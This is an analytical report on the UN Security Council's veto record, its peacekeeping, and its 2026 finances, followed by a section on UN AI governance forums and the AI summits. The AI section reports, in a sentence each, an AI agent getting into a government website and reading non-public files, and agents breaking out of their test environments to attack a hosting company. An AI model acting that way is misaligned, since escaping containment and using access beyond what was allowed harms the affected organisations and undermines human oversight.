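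The veto also keeps the UN from committing its members to a war against one of the great powers. But it prevents the Council from acting against any of the five permanent members, or against a state that one of them protects. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A defender of the Charter can therefore say that the founders chose paralysis in such cases, and that the alternative was a body without the great powers.

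By 7 April 2026 the five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia and the Soviet Union cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Sixty of the vetoes blocked applications for UN membership and did not directly concern stopping a war.

The count of vetoes also leaves out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain. The United Nations reports that Myanmar's delegate complained of "de facto vetoes" on his country, where 8,000 people had died and 3.6 million had fled their homes since the 2021 coup. So a fall in vetoes is not necessarily a good sign. According to a United Nations summary of 2025, vetoes fell that year to their lowest level since 2021, but the Council also took fewer decisions and fewer of its resolutions were unanimous.

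### Rwanda, 1994

The Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, although no member cast a veto. It had sent about 2,500 peacekeepers there to help carry out a peace agreement. The genocide began on 7 April 1994, and Belgium withdrew its contingent after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of its men. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to 270. It reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were so slow to provide them that only about 550 were in the country in late July, after the killing had largely ended. Estimates of the dead range from 500,000 to more than 800,000.

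An independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, reported in 1999 that the UN system as a whole had failed during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. It criticised the Secretariat, the Council and the member states, which it said lacked political will. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia in October 1993 and did not want another African mission. No change to the voting rule would have helped. Wider representation might not have helped either, since the Rwandan government whose forces were carrying out the genocide held one of the Council's elected seats at the time.

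Governments used the Council less for a while after its failures in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda. The number of UN peacekeepers fell from over 70,000 in 1993 to under 15,000 by the end of the decade, but later rose above 100,000. In 2005 the world's governments also responded to the Council's worst failure by declaring that they had a responsibility to protect people from genocide. They confirmed the Council's authority over the problem by agreeing to take any collective action through it.

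### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution that would have cleared the way for war. France threatened a veto, but the sponsors also lacked the nine votes needed to pass the draft, and they withdrew it on 17 March 2003. The invasion began three days later.

Supporters and opponents of the Iraq war disagreed about what the failure was. President George W. Bush said the Council had "not lived up to its responsibilities", meaning that it would not enforce its own demands on Iraq. Opponents could reply that the Council had done its job by refusing to approve the war, and that the United States had failed the Council. Pew's polling in spring 2003 found that both groups' opinion of the UN had fallen.

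The invading governments soon returned to the Council. On 22 May it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent, and in October it unanimously authorised a multinational force. The governments returned partly because others wanted a UN mandate before they would contribute soldiers. India had said in July that it could consider sending troops if there were a mandate. It sent none after October, so asking for a mandate may partly have been a polite way to refuse.

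### Ukraine, from February 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution against the invasion. *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (SCProcedure, 2022) records a vote of 11 to one, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. In April, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the Council that it should remove Russia, reform itself or dissolve. The Charter offers no way to remove Russia without its consent, because expelling a UN member requires a recommendation from the Council, which Russia could veto.

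The Council took three years to adopt a substantive resolution on the war in Ukraine. The United States drafted the resolution, which called for a swift end to the conflict without naming Russia as the aggressor. Russia vetoed an amendment to the text that eleven members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025).

### Gaza, from October 2023

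The United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. The other 14 members voted for the last two. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire for the month of Ramadan, with the United States abstaining, but American officials described the resolution as non-binding and the fighting went on.

When 14 members vote for a text and one vetoes it, it is clear who is responsible, which is often not the case at the consensus conferences on nuclear weapons. The veto may therefore protect the Council from some of the blame for results, at least among diplomats, but it exposes the Council to complaints about inequality, because the Charter gave that one state its power. President William Ruto of Kenya told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the equality proclaimed there "ends at the doors of the Security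 Council", as Prokerala's *World leaders demand UN Security Council reform* reports.

The signs of erosion after the four episodes are mixed.

| Sign | Rwanda | Iraq | Ukraine | Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public confidence | No regular international polls | Fell in most countries with earlier figures | Little immediate change in the United States | Lower in several countries, and very low among Israelis and Palestinians |
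| Withdrawal from the UN | None | None | None | None |
| Withheld money | American cap on peacekeeping dues in 1994, probably more because of Somalia | No lasting boycott over the war | No lasting boycott over the war | American refusal to pay in 2025, for many stated reasons |
| Disregarded decisions | Governments did not supply the troops | The United States and its allies acted without approval | Russia ignored the Assembly's demands | Fighting continued after the ceasefire demand |
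| Forum shifting | France led its own operation, with Council approval | A coalition formed outside the UN | Supporters of Ukraine went to the Assembly | Supporters of a ceasefire went to the Assembly, and the United States created the Board of Peace |

No state has left the UN over any of these failures. The most consistent sign of lost legitimacy is that states disregard the Council, but the governments that did so over Iraq and Ukraine wanted something it would not approve, and they may have thought no less of its authority in general.

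### Fewer decisions, more disputes

The Council has adopted fewer resolutions every year since 2021, down from 57 that year to 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Only 61.4% of the 2025 resolutions were unanimous. The need for decisions has not fallen, as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since 1946.

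The permanent members also disagree about whether some earlier decisions still apply. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China consider this invalid and say the sanctions ended for good that October. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, although 11 members supported it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Members had still not agreed who would chair the Council's committees that year, so the Iran sanctions committee could not operate.

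This is more damaging than an ordinary deadlock, because states can't comply with a decision if they disagree about whether it exists. But Russia and China based their case on the expiry date in a Council resolution and did not dispute the Council's right to impose sanctions. This fits Hurd's observation that governments resist the Council in its own terms.

On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. The draft would have endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and closed the peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mission's mandate would therefore run out the next day, after 35 years. The mission had never held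 the referendum it was meant to help prepare. Yet the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the territory, considered the American text worse than no decision. It had threatened to leave the peace process if the Council adopted that text, according to the Boston 25 News article of the same title.

### Taking a veto to the Assembly

Governments have had a way around the veto since November 1950, when the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, nine Council members or a majority of the UN's membership can call the Assembly into emergency session. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no permanent member can block it. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including the use of force, but cannot oblige anyone to take them.

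The procedure worked well in 1956, after Britain and France had joined Israel in attacking Egypt and vetoed the Council's response. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first large UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, but heavy financial pressure from the United States probably mattered more to Britain than the vote did. On 2 March 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but no comparable pressure could make Russia comply. In December 2023, it voted 153 to ten, with 23 abstentions, to demand a ceasefire in Gaza, but the war continued.

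In April 2022 the Assembly also decided, without a vote, to meet within ten working days of every veto. The member that cast the veto may explain it but does not have to. By late October 2026 the Assembly had held 21 such meetings, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026). Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that one of them dealt with the veto on the Iran panel. The Assembly's president called the practice an established expression of accountability but urged members not to let the debates become repetitive.

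These debates improve procedure more than results. They give 188 states a chance to question the five permanent members, and a government might hesitate to cast a veto it would be embarrassed to defend. There is no good evidence that this happens often. The number of vetoes fell in 2025, but so did the number of drafts that failed, and the United States twice vetoed texts that every other Council member supported.

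### Whether a larger Council would work better

Changing the Council's membership requires a Charter amendment. Two-thirds of the UN's members must approve it in the General Assembly, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members, must ratify it, according to Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The only such change began in 1963, when the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified it within two years. Permanent members may therefore ratify a change they first opposed, although this enlargement created no new vetoes.

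Most governments now say they want a larger Council but disagree about its composition. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan seek permanent seats for themselves and two African states. The African Union wants at least two permanent seats, with the veto for as long as it exists. A group led by Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent members, and Pakistan argues that more vetoes would increase the risk of paralysis. According to Elbalad News (2026), Spain wants to abolish the veto, while Russia supports adding seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America but not reducing the permanent members' privileges.

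In October 2026, China said it opposed negotiating from a draft text or setting a deadline before members had reached a clear consensus, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). It showed more interest in rotating regional seats. Waiting for consensus also suits China because it already has a permanent seat.

Adding vetoes would affect the Council's decisions far more than adding members. A 2005 proposal by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan would have expanded the Council to 25 members, including six new permanent members, and required 14 votes to pass a decision. Under the passage-probability measure, which treats yes and no votes as equally likely, a proposal has a 2.6% chance of passing in today's Council. In the larger Council, the chance would be 2.3% with the same five vetoes and 0.05% with eleven. Even if each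 state with a veto had a 90% chance of accepting a text, all five would accept it 59% of the time and all eleven 31%.

Enlarging the Council without adding vetoes would make it only slightly less able to reach decisions, and would partly address the complaint that Africa's 54 states have no permanent seat. But five states would still have more power than the rest. Giving the new members a veto would put them on equal terms with those five, but it would make deadlock much more likely and extend a privilege that, in Johnson's research, already reduces organisations' legitimacy.

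Hurd (2008) examined the arguments for enlargement and found little evidence that wider membership would make the Council more legitimate. A state gains little from having a neighbour on the Council if the two are rivals, as Pakistan and India are. However, governments themselves have long linked the Council's legitimacy to wider membership. allAfrica (2026) reports that many speakers in the Assembly's 2026 debate tied the UN's credibility to better representation. A larger Council might disappoint them, but their objection to the current membership is genuine.

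### The evidence on peacekeeping

The Council has a better record in conflicts where its five permanent members agree to send peacekeepers. In a 2013 study of African civil wars from 1991 to 2008, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon compared the number of UN personnel each month with the number of civilians killed by armed groups and governments. Their model predicts about 106 such deaths in a typical month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. In a later study, they found that increasing a force from zero to 10,000 troops reduced battle deaths by over 70%.

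Peacekeepers also help keep wars from starting again. Virginia Page Fortna estimated that their presence cut this risk by more than half. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti compared similar conflicts with and without UN missions. They found a similar benefit after wars had ended, but no clear sign that missions shortened wars still in progress.

The Council does not send peacekeepers at random, so these comparisons could be misleading. Missions would look more effective than they are if the Council chose easy cases, but Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is more fragile, which would make the comparisons underestimate their effect. The large reductions in the monthly models are less certain than the direction of the effect, because few missions had 8,000 or more troops and those missions differed from the rest in other ways.

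Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård simulated what would have happened if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013. They estimated that this would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping. In July 2026, the Assembly approved $5.1 billion for peacekeeping, 10% less than the year before (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). The simulated spending averages about $15 billion a year, some three times that budget.

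This does not help in a war like Ukraine's, where a permanent member is fighting, but it does mean that anyone who judges the Council only by its best-known failures will underestimate what it achieves. People in the host countries may judge it differently. In July 2022, crowds in eastern Congo attacked UN bases because the mission had not protected them from armed groups. In 2023, Mali's military government demanded that UN peacekeepers leave, citing their failure to improve security, though the mission had also been reporting abuses by Mali's army.

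### The UN's finances in 2026

On 28 January 2026 Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse" and said the UN could run out of cash by July, according to Reuters' *Guterres warns of UN's 'imminent financial collapse'*. Members had ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget. Massoud (2026) reports in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that the United States owed about 95% of this. An old rule worsened the shortage by requiring the UN to credit members with unspent money, even when it was unspent only because they had never paid it.

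The collapse did not come. On 30 June the Assembly approved a four-year trial that suspends the refunds when no cash backs them. The UN's controller compared this to getting a damaged boat to the coast and said it did not make the boat fit to keep sailing, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). In September the United States paid $725 million toward the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. At the end of the month it still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, the Congressional Research Service reports.

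The UN has cut 3,116 posts, and Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget 1.2% smaller than the 2026 budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Peacekeeping funding may not recover even if the regular budget does. Unpaid peacekeeping dues rose from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion in a year, and two states owe about 88% of them, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

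Withheld money is a sign of eroding legitimacy, but in the UN's case it is mainly evidence about one government, the United States. By the end of September 2026, 141 members had paid their regular dues in full, five more than a year earlier. President Trump says the UN has great potential but is not keeping the peace, which is a complaint about performance. His administration also objects to UN staff pay, bureaucracy and what it calls ideological waste, and it has offered to pay more in return for reforms. It would have little reason to bargain over the UN's pension fund if it had given up on the organisation. The dispute about legitimacy could still make the UN less effective, because the missions that save lives need the unpaid money.

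### Why governments still go to the Council

The veto gives the five permanent members a reason to keep the Council, because it protects them and their allies. They would lose this protection if they replaced the Council with a body that decided by majority vote. The United States left dozens of UN bodies in 2026 but kept its seat on the Council. The veto explains why the permanent members stay and why reform is so difficult, but it does not explain why anyone else cares what the Council approves.

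Other states have few alternatives to the Council. Guterres argues that no other body can legally require every member to comply with decisions on peace and security, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The nearest thing to a rival is Trump's Board of Peace, which he created to oversee his plan for Gaza and then presented as a new approach to global conflict. He chairs the Board and he alone can veto almost anything it might do, so governments that resent the vetoes of the Council's five permanent members are unlikely to prefer it. Of the 60 leaders he had invited, 25 had signed up by the end of January 2026, none of them from a major American ally.

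The United States took its Gaza plan to the Council even though it had vetoed six draft resolutions on the same war and could have gone ahead without a vote. It needed soldiers from other countries, and several possible contributors wanted a UN mandate first, as India had over Iraq. On 17 November 2025 the Council endorsed the plan, welcomed the Board of Peace and authorised an international force by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Lack of an alternative can't fully explain why the United States sought approval. The approval was worth having because it mattered to other governments or their voters.

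Governments may believe that the Council has the right to decide, as in Hurd's theory, or each may simply expect the others to ask for a mandate, as in Voeten's. These episodes do not show which explanation is right. The Iraq case is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Voeten's account, because a major power ignored the Council without serious consequences and governments still wanted mandates afterwards. But one breach may be too few to change what everyone expects, and there have been several since.

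The Council's survival is therefore good evidence that a security body can fail for decades and keep some of its authority. It is weaker evidence that other bodies could do the same, because few of them can offer great powers a veto or give a military operation legal cover. The Council's remaining authority is also narrower than its founders intended. Governments value its approval but often proceed without it when they can't get it. In October 2025 the Council backed Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks on Western Sahara. A year later, after the Russian veto, Morocco's royal palace said the conflict should no longer be on the Council's agenda.

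## The UN's AI forums and the AI summits

The Security Council can act against threats to peace, but most states have no vote in it. Every member state can take part on equal terms in the UN's main forum on artificial intelligence, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly never gave the Dialogue a security task. By December 2026 the Dialogue had met once, and the Scientific Panel created alongside it had published a preliminary report. Outside the UN, governments had held four AI summits since 2023.

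### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly created both bodies through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which members adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue is a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices, which members hoped would help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of its seven topics, which also include human rights, open-source software and poorer countries' lack of capacity. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and has no power to make rules or inspect developers.

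The Panel's task is also limited. Its 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, summarise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

Members restricted both bodies to non-military AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere, but still lets the bodies consider two of the dangers that most worry AI researchers: a private group using AI to make a biological weapon, and a civilian system escaping its developers' control. However, armies and companies can use the same models, so a government racing to give its armed forces better AI has a reason to resist limits on civilian AI too. The Dialogue's delegates have no mandate to discuss that race.

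The Dialogue's defenders can therefore point out that the resolution gives it no core security goal. But the Dialogue could do everything its mandate requires and still disappoint people who take UN officials' statements about it seriously. At the opening session, Guterres said that countries must turn participation into action to make AI safer, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said the Dialogue was about showing people that the UN was not "lost in the past or too slow to act". Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it, hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the UN.

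The Dialogue could clearly fail at one task. Before the second session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, its co-chairs are to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The result will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to start the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 contains no voting rule for this task. Even if a single objection could block agreement, deadlock would not be certain, since nobody forced a vote on the resolution itself. A more likely failure is a text that every government accepts because it requires nothing of them.

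### The case for including everyone

The UN argues for the Dialogue on the grounds that most countries had no part in earlier efforts. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Only members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, could have taken part in all seven, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count of 118 is therefore better evidence for the UN's argument, and it amounts to about 61% of the UN's membership.

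Whether including more countries improves security depends on the task. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the Panel's report, as cited in the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A limit on the most powerful systems would therefore depend mainly on two governments, as limits on nuclear arsenals do.

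Wide membership is more useful for reporting accidents and attacks, since each additional country adds information. In June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and read non-public files, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. Australia does not build the most advanced models, but its government had evidence of what one had done.

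### The first session, in Geneva

Estimates of attendance at the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, vary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil society project CADE, reports 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the table, but they may mean that all were entitled to attend rather than that all did.

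The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, Katie Strickland, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Over the previous six months, the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This affects how much a failure on security would damage the Dialogue's legitimacy. A government that wants computing power and trained staff could be satisfied with a forum that helped provide them but did nothing about catastrophic risk, while many other contributors would consider that forum a failure.

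The ranking is limited evidence, though. Most UN members are developing countries, so the governments' average priority reveals little about what the US or Chinese government wants. Contributors also chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The two goals overlap too, since a government with no technical experts cannot check whether a system is safe.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified:

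- AI has great promise, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

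The Geneva agenda also had four themes, and three of them fairly closely match items on this list. The fourth, safe, secure and trustworthy AI, has no direct counterpart. Delegates may have agreed on some of it, since protecting children is a form of safety, but the list contains nothing specific about losing control of AI or using it to build weapons.

The inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue legitimacy also makes agreement harder, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This is plausible for the common understandings, which need broad support. It is less convincing as an explanation of why governments have not agreed to limit dangerous AI, because the American government rejects global rules regardless of which other countries take part.

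Wide participation did not satisfy everyone about procedure either. According to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human rights groups, participants at a side event in Geneva complained that international AI forums had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities and did not explain how outside contributions shaped results. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments needed to carry out existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. Being invited may have been enough for such participants at the first session, but they will probably want more from the second.

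That session has new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), their predecessors reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those are nearly all the questions the new co-chairs have to settle.

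### The Scientific Panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and two countries abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Two of the 40 experts are American, the most the resolution allows from any country, so the United States did not lack representation. It also could not have been objecting to the Panel's performance, because the Panel had not yet done anything.

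The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next.

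The Panel also notes that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. A body that summarises existing research once a year cannot escape this problem. The Panel can publish shorter briefs in between, however, and in September it described how OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

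The AI Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise its evidence. Resolution 79/325 would have limited any recommendations anyway. The UN's climate panel also avoids prescribing policy, but governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The resolution gives them no such power over the AI Panel. This protects the Panel's text from the bargaining that shortened the NPT draft, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they never approved.

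Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in July that the preliminary report did not establish that the Panel is independent. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove the conflicts. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the first AI summit and covers many of the same risks as the Panel.

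Still, the Panel did what the Assembly asked and finished on time. Several participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought its report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building and into safety and security. The report is useful, but so far there is no sign that any government has changed its behaviour because of it.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Council has discussed AI every year since July 2023, when it held its first formal meeting on the subject. On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* quotes a European diplomat who told Reuters that these issues "fall squarely within the Security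 Council's mandate". The resolution on the Dialogue does not prevent the Council from acting on them.

Four people from outside government briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly discovered threats. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

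Bengio called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design and for governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about only a few companies and countries having powerful AI, and he warned against letting fear drive decisions. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

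All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. This is probably the easiest request to meet, because a government can report an accident without limiting what its companies build. Amodei's proposed ban on biological weapons has a precedent. In 2004 the Council unanimously required every state to adopt laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The briefers' requests show that some AI company leaders consider the Council worth addressing, but they don't show that the leaders accept its authority. Altman and Amodei could ask for international rules with little risk, knowing that the American government could veto them. They may still be sincere, since common rules would also restrain their competitors.

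### What the United States and China want from the UN

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international bodies should share best practices, not establish a "global regulatory scheme". The previous day, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios had said much the same in New Delhi in February (New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

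*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the US administration's objections to international efforts on AI governance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, these efforts often favour burdensome regulations, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values and are open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather spread American technology and the standards that come with it. These objections do not depend on whether the UN does its job well.

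Under President Biden, the American secretary of state chaired a Council meeting on AI in December 2024. The American position changed with the presidency, months before the General Assembly created the Dialogue, so the Dialogue's performance cannot explain the change. The Trump administration has not boycotted the UN's forums, but it treats them as places for talk.

China supports a larger role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries needed to keep improving regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. In May, he had told a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building that global governance must keep pace with the technology (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). That emphasis matches what most governments asked for in their submissions and lets China present itself as their ally against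 American dominance.

None of this commits China to a particular limit on its own developers. A country gives up little by supporting a UN forum that cannot bind anyone. If the United States dropped its opposition, others would find out how much regulation China was willing to accept.

The other permanent members are divided too. France's foreign minister urged countries to make common rules within the UN, while Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should rest on consensus among governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's demand for consensus among governments is hard to reconcile with the Dialogue, which companies and civil society groups also attend. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to make AI central to Britain's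 G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). A binding Council decision would need the consent of all five permanent members, including the two that want controls to stay national.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a small meeting about extreme risks, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there, including the United States and China, warned that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The series then grew, and its stated purpose changed.

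| Summit | Signatories of the main texts | Notable refusals | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending | Risks from the most advanced models |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
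| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI, with heavy promotion of investment |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers | Access to AI and its use for development |

The figures seem to fit the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that broad agreements are shallow. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the focus of the texts shifted from catastrophic harm to economic and social benefits. Kratsios rejected global governance at the New Delhi summit, but the United States was still able to endorse the summit's declaration because it was voluntary.

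However, the early texts did not bind anyone either. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* points out that the British, South Korean and French summits had produced only non-binding pledges. The 28 governments at Bletchley took the risks more seriously in their declaration but accepted no enforceable limits. Perhaps the most specific promise came from 16 AI companies, which agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies judge for themselves whether they have kept it.

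The timing also counts against wider participation as the main cause. Governments added innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in Seoul, which had no more signatories than Bletchley. The notable refusals to sign came from countries that had been at Bletchley, whereas one would expect them to come from new participants if those participants had pushed safety off the agenda. China did not sign in Seoul, and Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris. Britain objected that the Paris statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

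The host governments chose much of the new emphasis. France wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete in AI. India, the first host from the developing world, wanted to speak for countries that needed access to the technology. The United States had just elected a president who opposed most AI regulation. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, even though the institute had taken in no new members. The original 28 governments would very probably have moved away from catastrophic risk even if no others had joined them.

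Widening participation may still have contributed. A host that wants 88 signatures has a reason to leave out anything contentious, and the submissions to the Dialogue suggest that most governments care more about capacity than safety. But the hosts chose the guest list and the agenda together, so four summits are too few to separate their effects. A summit that invited every country and discussed only extreme risks would be a better test, but no government has tried this. Most proposals to redesign the summits involve fewer participants or separate meetings.

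### Signs of erosion after a short record

Most of the signs used to detect erosion in older bodies cannot yet be read for the Dialogue.

Governments cannot leave the Dialogue, because it has no membership separate from the UN's. They can only stay away or send someone less senior, as the United States arguably did in Geneva when it sent an adviser. But American officials had rejected global AI governance before the session, so that choice does not show that they had lost faith in the Dialogue.

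Governments cannot withhold dues either. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. A shortage of money could therefore reflect the UN's wider cash crisis rather than anyone's opinion of its AI work. The Dialogue also hasn't made any decisions that states could disregard. The common understandings of 2027 will be the first text that governments could visibly ignore, and it may contain no obligations.

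Regular international polls do not cover the Dialogue or the Panel. Few citizens are likely to have heard of either, so early news coverage could shape opinion of them. Neither has the "legitimacy dividend" that Lenz and Viola attribute to older bodies.

Only forum shifting is visible now, and it is ambiguous. China is founding its own AI organisation, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss AI incidents directly. Yet governments were working on AI in the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, long before the Dialogue existed, so they can hardly have moved that work out of the Dialogue. In one respect, governments have moved towards the UN. Five delegations mentioned AI in the Assembly's general debate four years ago, and speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in 2026. That indicates concern about AI and a wish to discuss it at the UN, although a speech commits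 a government to very little.

The summits have a slightly longer record, but it is no easier to interpret. Some governments refused to sign in Paris, which might have suggested decline, but the number of signatories rose again in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration asked too little of its signatories for that rise to show a recovery.

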